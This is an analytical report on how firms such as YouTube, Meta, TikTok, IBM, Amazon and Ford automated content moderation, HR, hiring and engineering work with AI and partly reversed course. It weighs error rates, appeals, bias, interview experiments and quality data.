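Users post more than people can review. Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in one quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Platforms therefore use classifiers, programs that learn from past decisions to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. A nudity classifier, for example, scores each photograph. The platform might delete those with the highest scores, leave up those with the lowest, and send the rest to a human reviewer.

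YouTube normally uses software to flag videos and human reviewers to decide whether they stay up. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). YouTube also trains the software on their decisions, so a platform that stops using reviewers loses a source of corrections.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take over more of a reviewer's job than older classifiers can. Older classifiers struggle with satire and changing slang, which language models are supposed to handle better, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In 2025 Meta was using language models to clear posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rule, so that its reviewers could focus on others, the American public radio station WYSU (2025) reported. A model that only clears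 posts can miss a violation, but it can also wrongly remove posts if it takes over the rest of the reviewers' queue.

### The removal threshold

The removal threshold is the score above which the software deletes a post without human review. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts break a rule. With a high threshold, the software removes 570 of them, misses 430, and wrongly removes 30 other posts. With a lower threshold, it removes 900 and misses only 100, but wrongly removes 600 other posts.

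Reviewers let the platform avoid much of this trade-off. It can delete the 600 highest-scoring posts automatically and send the next 900 to people, who remove the 330 that broke the rule and leave the other 570 up. Without reviewers, the platform must either leave all 900 up or take them all down. A better classifier would put fewer posts in this uncertain middle group, while moving the threshold only changes which kind of mistake is more common.

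Precision is the share of removals that were correct. In the example, it is 95% with the high threshold and 60% with the low one. Because precision doesn't count missed violations, a platform can often raise it just by removing less content.

### YouTube sends its reviewers home

In March 2020, COVID-19 lockdowns kept YouTube's 10,000 moderators from coming in to work, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice As Many Videos Between April and June*. YouTube chose to let its software remove videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some of them broke no rule. Limiting removals to what its remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

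YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in these areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently. To limit the harm, YouTube mostly did not issue strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, and it assigned more staff to appeals.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, up from 5.6 million in the previous quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The largest groups were videos removed under child safety rules (3.8 million) and as spam (3.2 million), according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

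YouTube's greater reliance on automated moderation during the lockdowns is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes how something works and allows a before-and-after comparison. YouTube did not choose the timing, and it had not decided that its software was ready to moderate without reviewers. But it began removing content more aggressively at the same time as it lost its reviewers, so the results can't show how accurate the software would have been with a higher threshold for removal. The lockdowns may also have changed what people uploaded.

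### How many of YouTube's removals were wrong?

YouTube video owners filed about 325,000 appeals in the second quarter, up from 166,000 in the first, according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. YouTube reinstated about 161,000 videos, up from 41,000. About half of the appeals succeeded, compared with the usual 25%.

The reinstated videos were about 1.4% of all removals, but the true error rate may be different because owners appealed fewer than 3% of removals. The 50% success rate can't be applied to every removal either, since people who believe they broke no rule are more likely to appeal. Any estimate depends on what share of wronged owners appealed and won. If one in ten did, YouTube wrongly removed about 1.6 million videos, or 14% of the total. If half did, it wrongly removed about 320,000, or just under 3%.

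Many owners of removed videos had little reason to complain. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that over half of the removed videos had no views, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Axios puts the share at 42%. A spammer who loses a video will probably upload another instead of complaining, but an ordinary user whose clip had no views might do the same.

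Owners appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but in the second quarter their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. If the same kinds of people appealed and YouTube judged their appeals by the same standard, the share of removals that were wrongful roughly doubled. Since the number of removals also doubled, the number of wrongful ones roughly quadrupled.

### The reviewers return

By September 2020 YouTube had brought back its human moderators to decide which of the potentially harmful videos flagged by machines should be removed. Mohan said that trained people make more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment, according to Search Engine Journal.

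YouTube's return to human review was a rollback of an emergency measure, and the company still had the reviewers it needed to do it. YouTube had expected more wrongful removals when it adopted the measure, and in August it was already sending reviewers back to the most important areas as they became available. MyJoyOnline therefore went too far in calling Mohan's remarks an "admission of failure".

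### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has made lasting cuts to its moderation staff. In October 2024 it laid off several hundred employees in Malaysia, many of them moderators, as it moved towards more automated moderation. In August 2025 it put several hundred jobs in the United Kingdom at risk. AI was only part of the reason for the British cuts, because TikTok also planned to move some of the work to other European offices and outside firms.

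TikTok said in 2024 that automation accounted for about 80% of its removals, and in 2025 that the share was over 85%. This share doesn't measure how accurate the removals were. It would rise if the software got better at finding violations, but also if TikTok lowered its removal threshold or employed fewer people to find violations. It is therefore unclear whether the cuts led to more wrongful removals.

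### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules, once they consistently performed better than its existing methods. It would also rely less on outside firms, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

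In Meta's early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had covered about 80 languages before.

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Wallace's Fortune article *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Insiders told the Financial Times that the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta denies this and says it wants better moderation. It has continued the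 programme despite dropping the November layoffs planned under Project OT.

### Meta's error figures

Meta's data on wrongful removals is better than YouTube's was in 2020 because it does not depend on appeals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company has people check samples of removed content against its rules. Sometimes two people check the same item, and a third decides if they disagree.

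For the third quarter of 2025, the first for which it published global figures, Meta reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but that figure is low mainly because Meta removes so little of what people post.

Meta counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, according to Nightingale's article for the conservative site The Post Millennial, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. That is over 570,000 a day across the two platforms. If one in ten of YouTube's removals in the second quarter of 2020 had been wrong, that would have been about 1.1 million videos, seven times the number it reinstated.

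By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision on Instagram improved while Meta was moving work to language models, so the models may have helped. But precision on Facebook barely changed, and both averages combine decisions by language models, older software and people.

Meta tracks missed violations through prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credited language models for the drop. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributed to real-world events.

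Both explanations may be right, but a change in how Meta measures prevalence can also look like a change in content. Meta has started using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In 2025 Meta retrained the reviewers who label its samples, and it said this was largely why the measured prevalence of several kinds of violation went up.

Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period". Meta said its error rate was consistent for the rest of that quarter.

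### Wrongful account bans

Meta's precision figures count pieces of content, but losing an account can do much more damage than losing a post. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on reporting by The New York Times, describes the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

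Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

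Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said the company's older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times raised. If so, these cases don't count against the language models. They still point to a problem with appeals, because better software for detecting violations would not have helped Rodney reach someone who could see that hackers had taken her account.

It is also unclear how many appeals people still handle. Constantin reports that Meta said in March that AI would take on appeals, and describes Hanson's appeal as automated. But Meta's announcement that month gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example of decisions in which people would keep a key role. Both accounts can be true if software rejects most appeals and passes a few to a person. Meta has since had to promise a simpler way to challenge its decisions in the European Union, according to The Brussels Times' *EU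 forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

### Errors during the 2026 elections

In October 2026 the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Wallace reports that Meta's automatic translation had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into ones calling him a future president. The campaign also said that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. A Brazilian newspaper reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that there were restrictions on his accounts.

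The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring anyone. Bolsonaro's campaign later said it had been treated unfairly too, which counts against deliberate bias in his favour. But prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation. Lula won the election on 25 October.

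Meta gave the court a list of 17 measures, including one under which a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. If this review was new, it was a rollback limited to a few accounts and made under threat of a fine.

In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition of protest groups, on 17 October, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not access it for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Meta also blamed an error for restrictions on a Florida Senate candidate.

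A protest group is likely to post unusually often on the day of its protest, so a system that treats heavy activity as suspicious is most likely to suspend the group's account when the group needs it most. Reinstating the account two hours later does not make up for the posts the group could not make in that time.

The Oversight Board (2026), a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. Meta's cross-check programme can guarantee human review before Meta acts against important accounts, but No Kings was not in it. The Board also said that Meta should have passed the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts to expert reviewers, and that Meta still publishes no measures of how well its election enforcement works. Meta's global precision figures don't measure this, because a few wrongful suspensions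 in election week would barely change an average over hundreds of millions of removals.

These errors involved translation, fraud rules for advertisers and account security. It is not clear that language models made any of them, so the errors are better evidence that Meta lacked people in the right places to correct its software quickly.

Meta employees made a similar complaint to The Guardian in November, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half their staff, and said that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One employee tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to get help with a complicated case, even for users who know someone at Meta. These employees are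 anonymous and may fear for their jobs, but they are well placed to know whether anyone still handles such cases.

According to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That is about six times as many per month. Some of the rise may reflect more people reporting to the group as it became better known, and some of the takedowns may have been correct.

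### Is Meta's AI more accurate than its reviewers?

Meta responds to these criticisms by saying that, in tests, its newer systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If both figures are right, Meta has done more than lower its threshold for removing posts, which would have caught more violations but also caused more wrongful removals. The claim is plausible, since reviewers often work quickly and may not know the language or understand the joke. But Meta ran the tests itself, and the two percentages don't give outsiders enough information to judge the results.

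As with Klarna's satisfaction scores, a good average can hide worse results on the hardest cases. Suppose 90% of cases are easy, and people get 8% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 9.2%. If the AI gets 6% of the easy cases and 26% of the hard ones wrong, its overall rate is 8.0%, which is 13% lower. Yet it makes 30% more mistakes on the hard cases, where employees say it struggles. Meta's own early results suggest that accuracy varies a lot by category, since mistakes on sexual solicitation fell by more than 60%. Separate results for each rule and language would show whether any got worse.

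The comparison also depends on who the human reviewers were and who graded the answers. Contractors with a few seconds per post are easier for a model to outperform than experts with time to look at the context. The models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder, so they may have picked up some of the reviewers' habits. If the people who graded the test share those habits, they will mark some of the models' mistakes as correct.

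The model may also have changed. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Results for Gemini may not hold for Muse Spark, or vice versa.

Wrongful removals can increase even when the error rate really falls. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that their number rises if the company removes more content and the share of removals that are wrong stays the same. If that share fell by 13% while total removals rose by 20%, wrongful removals would still rise by about 4%. Software that can check more posts in more languages makes such an increase more likely.

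Finally, the test counts mistakes but doesn't measure how much harm they do. A deleted comment and a deleted business account may each count as one error, and the harm from either depends on how soon someone corrects it. Meta could show this by publishing how often people overturn the AI's decisions on appeal and how long appeals take. YouTube published how often its removals were overturned in 2020, and that figure was the clearest sign that its software was removing too much.

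## What happened in hiring and human resources?

IBM, the American technology company, often appears on lists of firms that replaced staff with AI and then changed their minds. The claim usually rests on the fact that IBM's human resources (HR) chatbot, AskHR, resolves about 94% of employees' requests, while the company plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. IBM has given other reasons for the hiring than the one these facts together suggest, which is that it needs people to handle the remaining 6% of requests. The 94% figure also covers less than it seems to.

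### What the 94% measures

AskHR answers questions about pay, leave and benefits, and does tasks such as writing employment verification letters. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, which describes the system to potential customers, gives the figure as a "94% containment rate of common questions". The figure therefore excludes uncommon questions. If IBM uses "containment" in the usual sense, it also includes conversations in which the employee gave up.

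IBM drops these limits elsewhere in its marketing. *AI for human resources (HR)* says 94% of inquiries are "resolved instantly", while *watsonx Orchestrate handles 94% of our common HR tasks* claims a 94% cut in HR workloads. The second claim is hard to reconcile with IBM's other figures, which show support tickets falling by 75% since 2016 and HR operating costs by 40% over four years. These are still large reductions, but IBM sells the software behind AskHR and, like Salesforce, has a reason to present its own results favourably.

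IBM did cut HR jobs. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote in 2023 that AI had reduced the number of HR staff doing manual work from 700 to fewer than 50 (Fortune, 2023). He later told The Wall Street Journal that IBM's total employment had risen because the savings paid for more programmers and salespeople (Entrepreneur, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*). SHRM, an association of HR professionals, noted that IBM did not say when it made the cuts.

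### How IBM forced managers to use the chatbot

IBM partly reversed course on its AskHR chatbot, but years before the hiring plan. Employees ignored the chatbot when IBM introduced it in 2017. In 2018 the company told its 21,000 first-line managers that HR staff would no longer answer their questions, according to *IBM's CHRO weighs in on lessons learned from an early AI rollout* (Burleigh, 2024). It also shut down the global HR phone number and email address.

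Satisfaction with HR at IBM fell from +19 to −35 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO*. It has since risen to +74. *AskHR*, IBM's own history of the project, attributes the recovery to instant handling of routine tasks, the addition of generative AI, and changes that let managers reach a live expert faster.

The last of these is a small rollback. IBM had made the AskHR chatbot the only way to get help, then made it easier to reach a person through it. A manager who asks AskHR about a poorly performing employee may now reach an expert in designing learning plans. But managers still have to start with AskHR, and IBM has not said how much of the recovery came from better access to people. It says it would run a pilot first if it were starting again.

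### Why IBM is tripling entry-level hiring

At a conference in New York in February 2026, IBM's head of HR, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced the company's plan to triple entry-level hiring. According to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), she said AI could now do most of the work beginners had been hired for a few years earlier. She had rewritten the jobs so that managers would still see a reason to hire beginners. Junior software developers, for example, now write less routine code and spend more time with customers.

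LaMoreaux's main argument was that a company that stops hiring beginners will run short of experienced staff in three to five years, according to IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*. Recruiting experienced staff from competitors costs more, and they take longer to settle in. The headline of Fore (2026), *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*, says IBM acted "after finding the limits of AI adoption", but in the article LaMoreaux gives the reasons above, which would apply even if AskHR answered every question correctly.

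IBM's plan to triple entry-level US hiring is therefore a separate staffing decision, except possibly in the HR department. Constantz reports in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that junior HR staff now step in when chatbots fall short, correct their output and talk to managers. LaMoreaux said in 2025 that she needed more entry-level HR staff than before AskHR. Correcting a chatbot is new work, but HR staff have always answered managers' difficult questions, so IBM may have handed some of that work back to them. IBM has not said how many of the new recruits will do this work, and the plan also covers software, consulting, infrastructure and marketing.

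The size of the expansion is also unknown, because IBM declined to say how many recruits it was tripling from. In late 2025, a week after Krishna said IBM would probably hire more graduates, the company announced that it would cut thousands of jobs. It expected the cuts and new hiring together to leave its American headcount roughly flat.

IBM presents automation as a way to pay for such hiring. Its finance chief, Jim Kavanaugh, said productivity gains worth $4.5 billion over three years had given the company room to invest in growth (Knight, 2026, *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy*).

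### The 8,000 supposed dismissals

According to an older story, IBM dismissed 8,000 people, mostly in HR, and then quietly rehired the same number. The Week's *IBM's hiring reset* (2025) says IBM needed the new staff because its AI tool, AskHR, could not handle work that required empathy and judgement.

The number appears to come from a forecast. In May 2023 Krishna told Bloomberg that AI and automation could replace 30% of about 26,000 back-office jobs over five years (Ford, 2023, *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*). That is 7,800 jobs. IBM said part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left. It was also cutting about 5,000 jobs that year, but it had announced those cuts earlier.

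The claim that IBM rehired people to replace those it cut is also weak. People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency* has "quietly rehires to fill the gaps" in its headline, but reports that the new jobs were in areas far removed from traditional HR.

### Amazon's CV-scoring tool

Amazon's attempt to automate recruitment failed more clearly. In October 2018 Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters that a team in Edinburgh had begun work in 2014 on software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised the software was not treating men and women equally for software developer and other technical jobs.

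Amazon trained the software on CVs received over ten years, most of them from men. A program that favours applicants who resemble past recruits will mark down anything rare among those recruits, even if the few women hired did just as well as the men. Amazon's software penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

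Amazon changed the software to treat those terms as neutral, but it could not rule out that the software would discriminate in other ways. Even without the applicant's sex or the word "women's", a CV contains many other clues, such as hobbies, schools and writing style, and a program trained on the same past decisions can learn to use them. Someone has to look for each clue, and some have no obvious connection to sex.

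Besides being biased, the software often recommended unqualified people, with results that seemed almost random, according to Dastin's sources. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 after executives lost hope in the project.

When Amazon abandoned its recruiting tool, people had little work to take back because they were still choosing whom to hire. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

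### HireVue's facial analysis

The American company HireVue sells video interview software that records applicants' answers to set questions. Its automated assessments used to score facial movements as well as what applicants said and how they said it. In 2019 its chief psychologist told The Washington Post that facial movements could make up 29% of a person's score. That November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about HireVue to the American consumer protection regulator.

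HireVue stopped including facial analysis in new assessments in 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. It said its language analysis had improved so much that the visual data no longer added significant value. If HireVue's statements are right, facial movements could change an applicant's score considerably while adding little to its accuracy. An applicant with an unusual expression, perhaps because of a disability, could have lost marks for no good reason.

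HireVue did not hand any work back to people. Its software kept scoring applicants' answers but used one fewer source of data. Employers could still watch the recordings themselves.

### Why employers returned to in-person interviews

In 2025 some employers began to distrust video interviews because applicants were using AI programs that listen to the interviewer's questions and display answers on the screen, including working code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast in June that the company was bringing back at least one in-person round to check that applicants knew the fundamentals. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Cisco and McKinsey had also returned to some in-person interviews.

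Employers also worried about impostors. In a Gartner survey of 3,000 job applicants, 6% admitted that they had posed as someone else in an interview or had someone else pose as them. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher.

These changes are not rollbacks of automation, though they are easy to mistake for them. Google's interviewers were already people, who met applicants by video. The company gave up video interviews, which had become easier to cheat in, even though its head of recruiting had said they made hiring about two weeks faster.

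Companies can supervise applicants in person and still have an AI interview them. In the largest experiment on AI-led interviews, some applicants travelled to a recruitment centre and talked to the AI there by phone.

### An experiment with 70,000 applications

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested what happens when AI takes over job interviews. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible.

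The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and the rest to a choice between the two. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so differences in their results should come from the interview process. The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision.

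More applicants in the AI group got jobs:

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI process produced about ten more offers, ten more starts and eight more people still at work a month later. All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. The results surprised the firm's recruiters, 61% of whom had expected AI-led interviews to be of lower quality.

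In the paper, among everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. Among those who started the job, about 82% of both the AI-interviewed and human-interviewed groups stayed that long. The AI group did better because more people received offers and fewer dropped out before their first day. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* wrongly describes the 6% difference as applying only to people who started the job.

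The AI interviewer may have helped by covering more topics. Half of its interviews reached at least ten, compared with a quarter of those led by people. Recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a basic requirement, such as living close enough to the job, which is sensible and may explain part of the gap.

Most applicants did not object to the AI. When they had a choice, 78% chose it, perhaps partly because they could talk to it at any hour. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall, though they found the AI less natural. In the AI group, 5% of interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical failures.

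### What the recruiters still decided

After each AI-led interview in the experiment, a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the applicant's results on a standardised language and reasoning test, then decided whether to make an offer. The experiment therefore supports automating the interview, but it did not test software that chooses whom to hire, a decision Amazon's software was meant to help make.

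Recruiters also scored the AI's interviews higher than their own, mostly by rating more applicants as average instead of poor. But those scores influenced job offers roughly 30% to 50% less than scores from the recruiters' own interviews did, depending on the statistical controls, and the language test influenced offers more. This suggests that recruiters were less willing to rely on interviews they hadn't led.

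Recruiters judged the interviews they led, while someone who had not taken part judged each AI-led interview. Some of the extra offers could come from having a separate judge instead of from better questions. A third group, in which one recruiter led the interview and another judged it, would help tell the two explanations apart.

Recruiters may have been more lenient with the AI's interviews, but the retention figures suggest that this did little harm. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that the hired workers were no less productive. This helps answer the concern that fluent AI conversations can reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job, which was raised in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment.

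Hiring took longer when AI conducted the interviews and recruiters still made the decisions. Among applicants who were interviewed remotely and went on to start work, the median time from first contact for an interview to a decision was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 days in the human group. The AI reached applicants sooner, but the whole process still took 22 days, compared with 19 in the human group. The main delay was now the wait for a recruiter to review the interview.

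The savings are also uncertain where wages are low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human-led interview costs about $2.48 in a market like the Philippines, and an AI-led one between $1.30 and $3.03. A firm would need 8,475 interviews to recover a set-up cost of $10,000 at the lowest AI price, and would never recover it at the highest. Their formula has no separate term for the time recruiters spend reviewing AI-led interviews, and including that time would make the AI look less attractive.

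The researchers had close ties to the firm. It supplied the data, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position there after the study. But the firm had no role in the analysis, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results.

Two smaller experiments at another recruitment platform also favour AI interviews. In *Better Together* (2025), applicants shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed the final human interview more often than those shortlisted from CVs alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one comparison and 20 in another. The margins of error are wide, and the second result could be due to chance. Some applicants dropped out rather than complete the AI interview, and whether they did seemed to depend more on how keen they were to find a job than on how well they were likely to do. An employer that requires an AI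 interview may therefore lose good applicants who don't want to spend the time.

Jabarian cautions that voice AI is currently best suited to structured jobs with many applicants, according to Chicago Booth. Call-centre jobs fit that description much better than the engineering jobs for which Google brought back in-person interviews.

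## What happened in engineering and software work?

It is hard to tell whether AI has made engineering work better or worse, because it can take years to discover engineers' mistakes. A badly designed car part may pass every factory inspection and still lead to a recall three years later. The two best-documented cases are Ford, which hired experienced engineers after its AI tools worked less well than it had hoped, and Meta, which planned smaller software teams built around AI and then dropped part of the plan.

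### Why Ford hired 350 veteran engineers

Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told reporters on 24 June 2026 that the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" and had not got the results it wanted, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*. Over three years, Ford had hired about 350 veteran engineers to help fix this. Its executives were explaining how Ford had come top among mainstream brands in a well-known survey of new-car quality, announced the next day.

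Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had mistakenly thought that giving an AI system its design requirements would produce a high-quality product. He said Ford had not paid enough attention to the experience of engineers who had worked on many generations of its cars. Written requirements leave out much of what those engineers know. They might include how much heat a hose must withstand, for example, but not that earlier hoses wore through where they passed a certain bracket.

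Ford's veteran engineers now run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*).

Ford kept using AI, including a system that checks cars on the assembly line. Ordinary smartphones photograph hose and electrical connections, and the software alerts an operator if something looks wrong. Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants. They can spot a loose hose but can't detect that the design puts the hose in a bad place. Ford's AI therefore seems to have been more useful for checking that workers had built a car as designed than for judging the design, although it is unclear exactly which tools fell short.

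The design reviews best fit the definition of a rollback, because people are again doing checks that Ford had increasingly left to software. Reprogramming AI tools is new work, and training juniors was never automated. Ford has not said how the 350 people divide their time.

### Did Ford replace these engineers with AI?

In *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, Moore (2026) reports that Poon said many of the most experienced engineers had retired or left before Ford had built their knowledge into its AI systems. Headlines about Ford "rehiring" engineers suggest that it dismissed them, gave their work to AI and then had to ask them back, but nothing the executives said supports this. None of the coverage by Moore, Rogelberg or SupplyChainBrain reports that Ford dismissed anyone to make way for AI. Ford may have worried less about losing experienced people because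 it expected software to make up for them, but that is speculation.

Many of the 350 specialists had worked for Ford before, but others came from its suppliers. Bussewitz describes them as "hired or promoted", which implies that some were already on the staff. Moore says Ford rehired "some 300", while a Ford spokesperson told Rogelberg that the company had hired more than 350. The number returning to Ford is unknown.

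### Ford's quality ranking and recalls

In one year, Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in the Initial Quality survey by the research firm J.D. Power. It was Ford's first win in 16 years, and only two luxury brands, Porsche and Genesis, scored higher. Ford also improved more than any comparable brand, so weaker results from its rivals are unlikely to be the main reason for its rise.

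The survey doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the veterans. Ford also credits its AI vision systems and a "culture change", and its chief executive, Jim Farley, attributed the result mostly to staff paying attention to very small details. The timing is also inconclusive, because Ford was still tenth in 2025, about two years after the hiring began. New design reviews may take that long to affect the cars on sale, or something else may have changed in the final year.

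The survey also covers only the first three months of ownership. A design review should prevent some faults that owners notice at once, but many failures that worry experienced engineers, such as parts that wear out early, appear much later.

Ford has done poorly on recalls, which reflect those later failures. In July 2025 it set a record for the most recalls by a carmaker in a single year, with 90. It was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States in June 2026. Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator" and expected them to fall as newer vehicles replaced older ones, but would not say when.

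Galhotra is right that recalls lag. A car recalled in 2026 may have been on the road before Ford hired any of the veterans, and a company that starts looking harder for defects may even recall more cars at first. Nobody can yet tell from the recall record whether the veterans have succeeded or failed.

Ford's costs are also hard to interpret. Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and that it expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026. The two figures may cover different kinds of cost, so they don't establish a fall of almost 80%. Farley said that lower warranty and recall costs were contributing to savings of hundreds of millions of dollars, but he didn't say how much of that was due to the engineers.

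Ford could better test whether the veteran engineers mattered by comparing parts they reviewed with similar parts they did not, and following both for several years. Until then, the best evidence that they mattered is the opinion of Ford's executives. The executives know the company well, but they were also explaining a success, and saying that they value experienced staff reflects well on them.

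### Meta's plan for smaller teams

Meta's Project OT was a plan for AI to take over work from engineers the company still employed. Katie Paul described it for Reuters in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), using internal documents, posts and recordings, as well as interviews with more than 20 people.

The idea grew out of a trial in 2025. Ime Archibong, a Meta product executive, set up five "pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer who used AI tools, according to TechSpot. They had four weeks to build a prototype, whereas Meta's teams usually planned in six-month cycles. Executives had also visited and admired Asian start-ups organised around AI. By October 2025 Meta was encouraging other teams to adopt the model in an internal "AI-Native Playbook", according to Arise TV's *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second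 Layoff Wave*.

Under the model, pods of three to five "builders" would replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Replacing a team of ten with a pod of four is a 60% cut, equal to the largest that Meta's executives considered for some teams in 2026. A start-up that has always had four engineers is weak evidence of what happens when a company removes six engineers from a team of ten, because the start-up's four already know all of its software.

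Meta planned to shrink teams by laying people off, moving them elsewhere, closing vacancies and pushing out those it considered poor performers. A human resources executive projected that the reduction would be at least as large as Meta's cuts of about 25% three years earlier.

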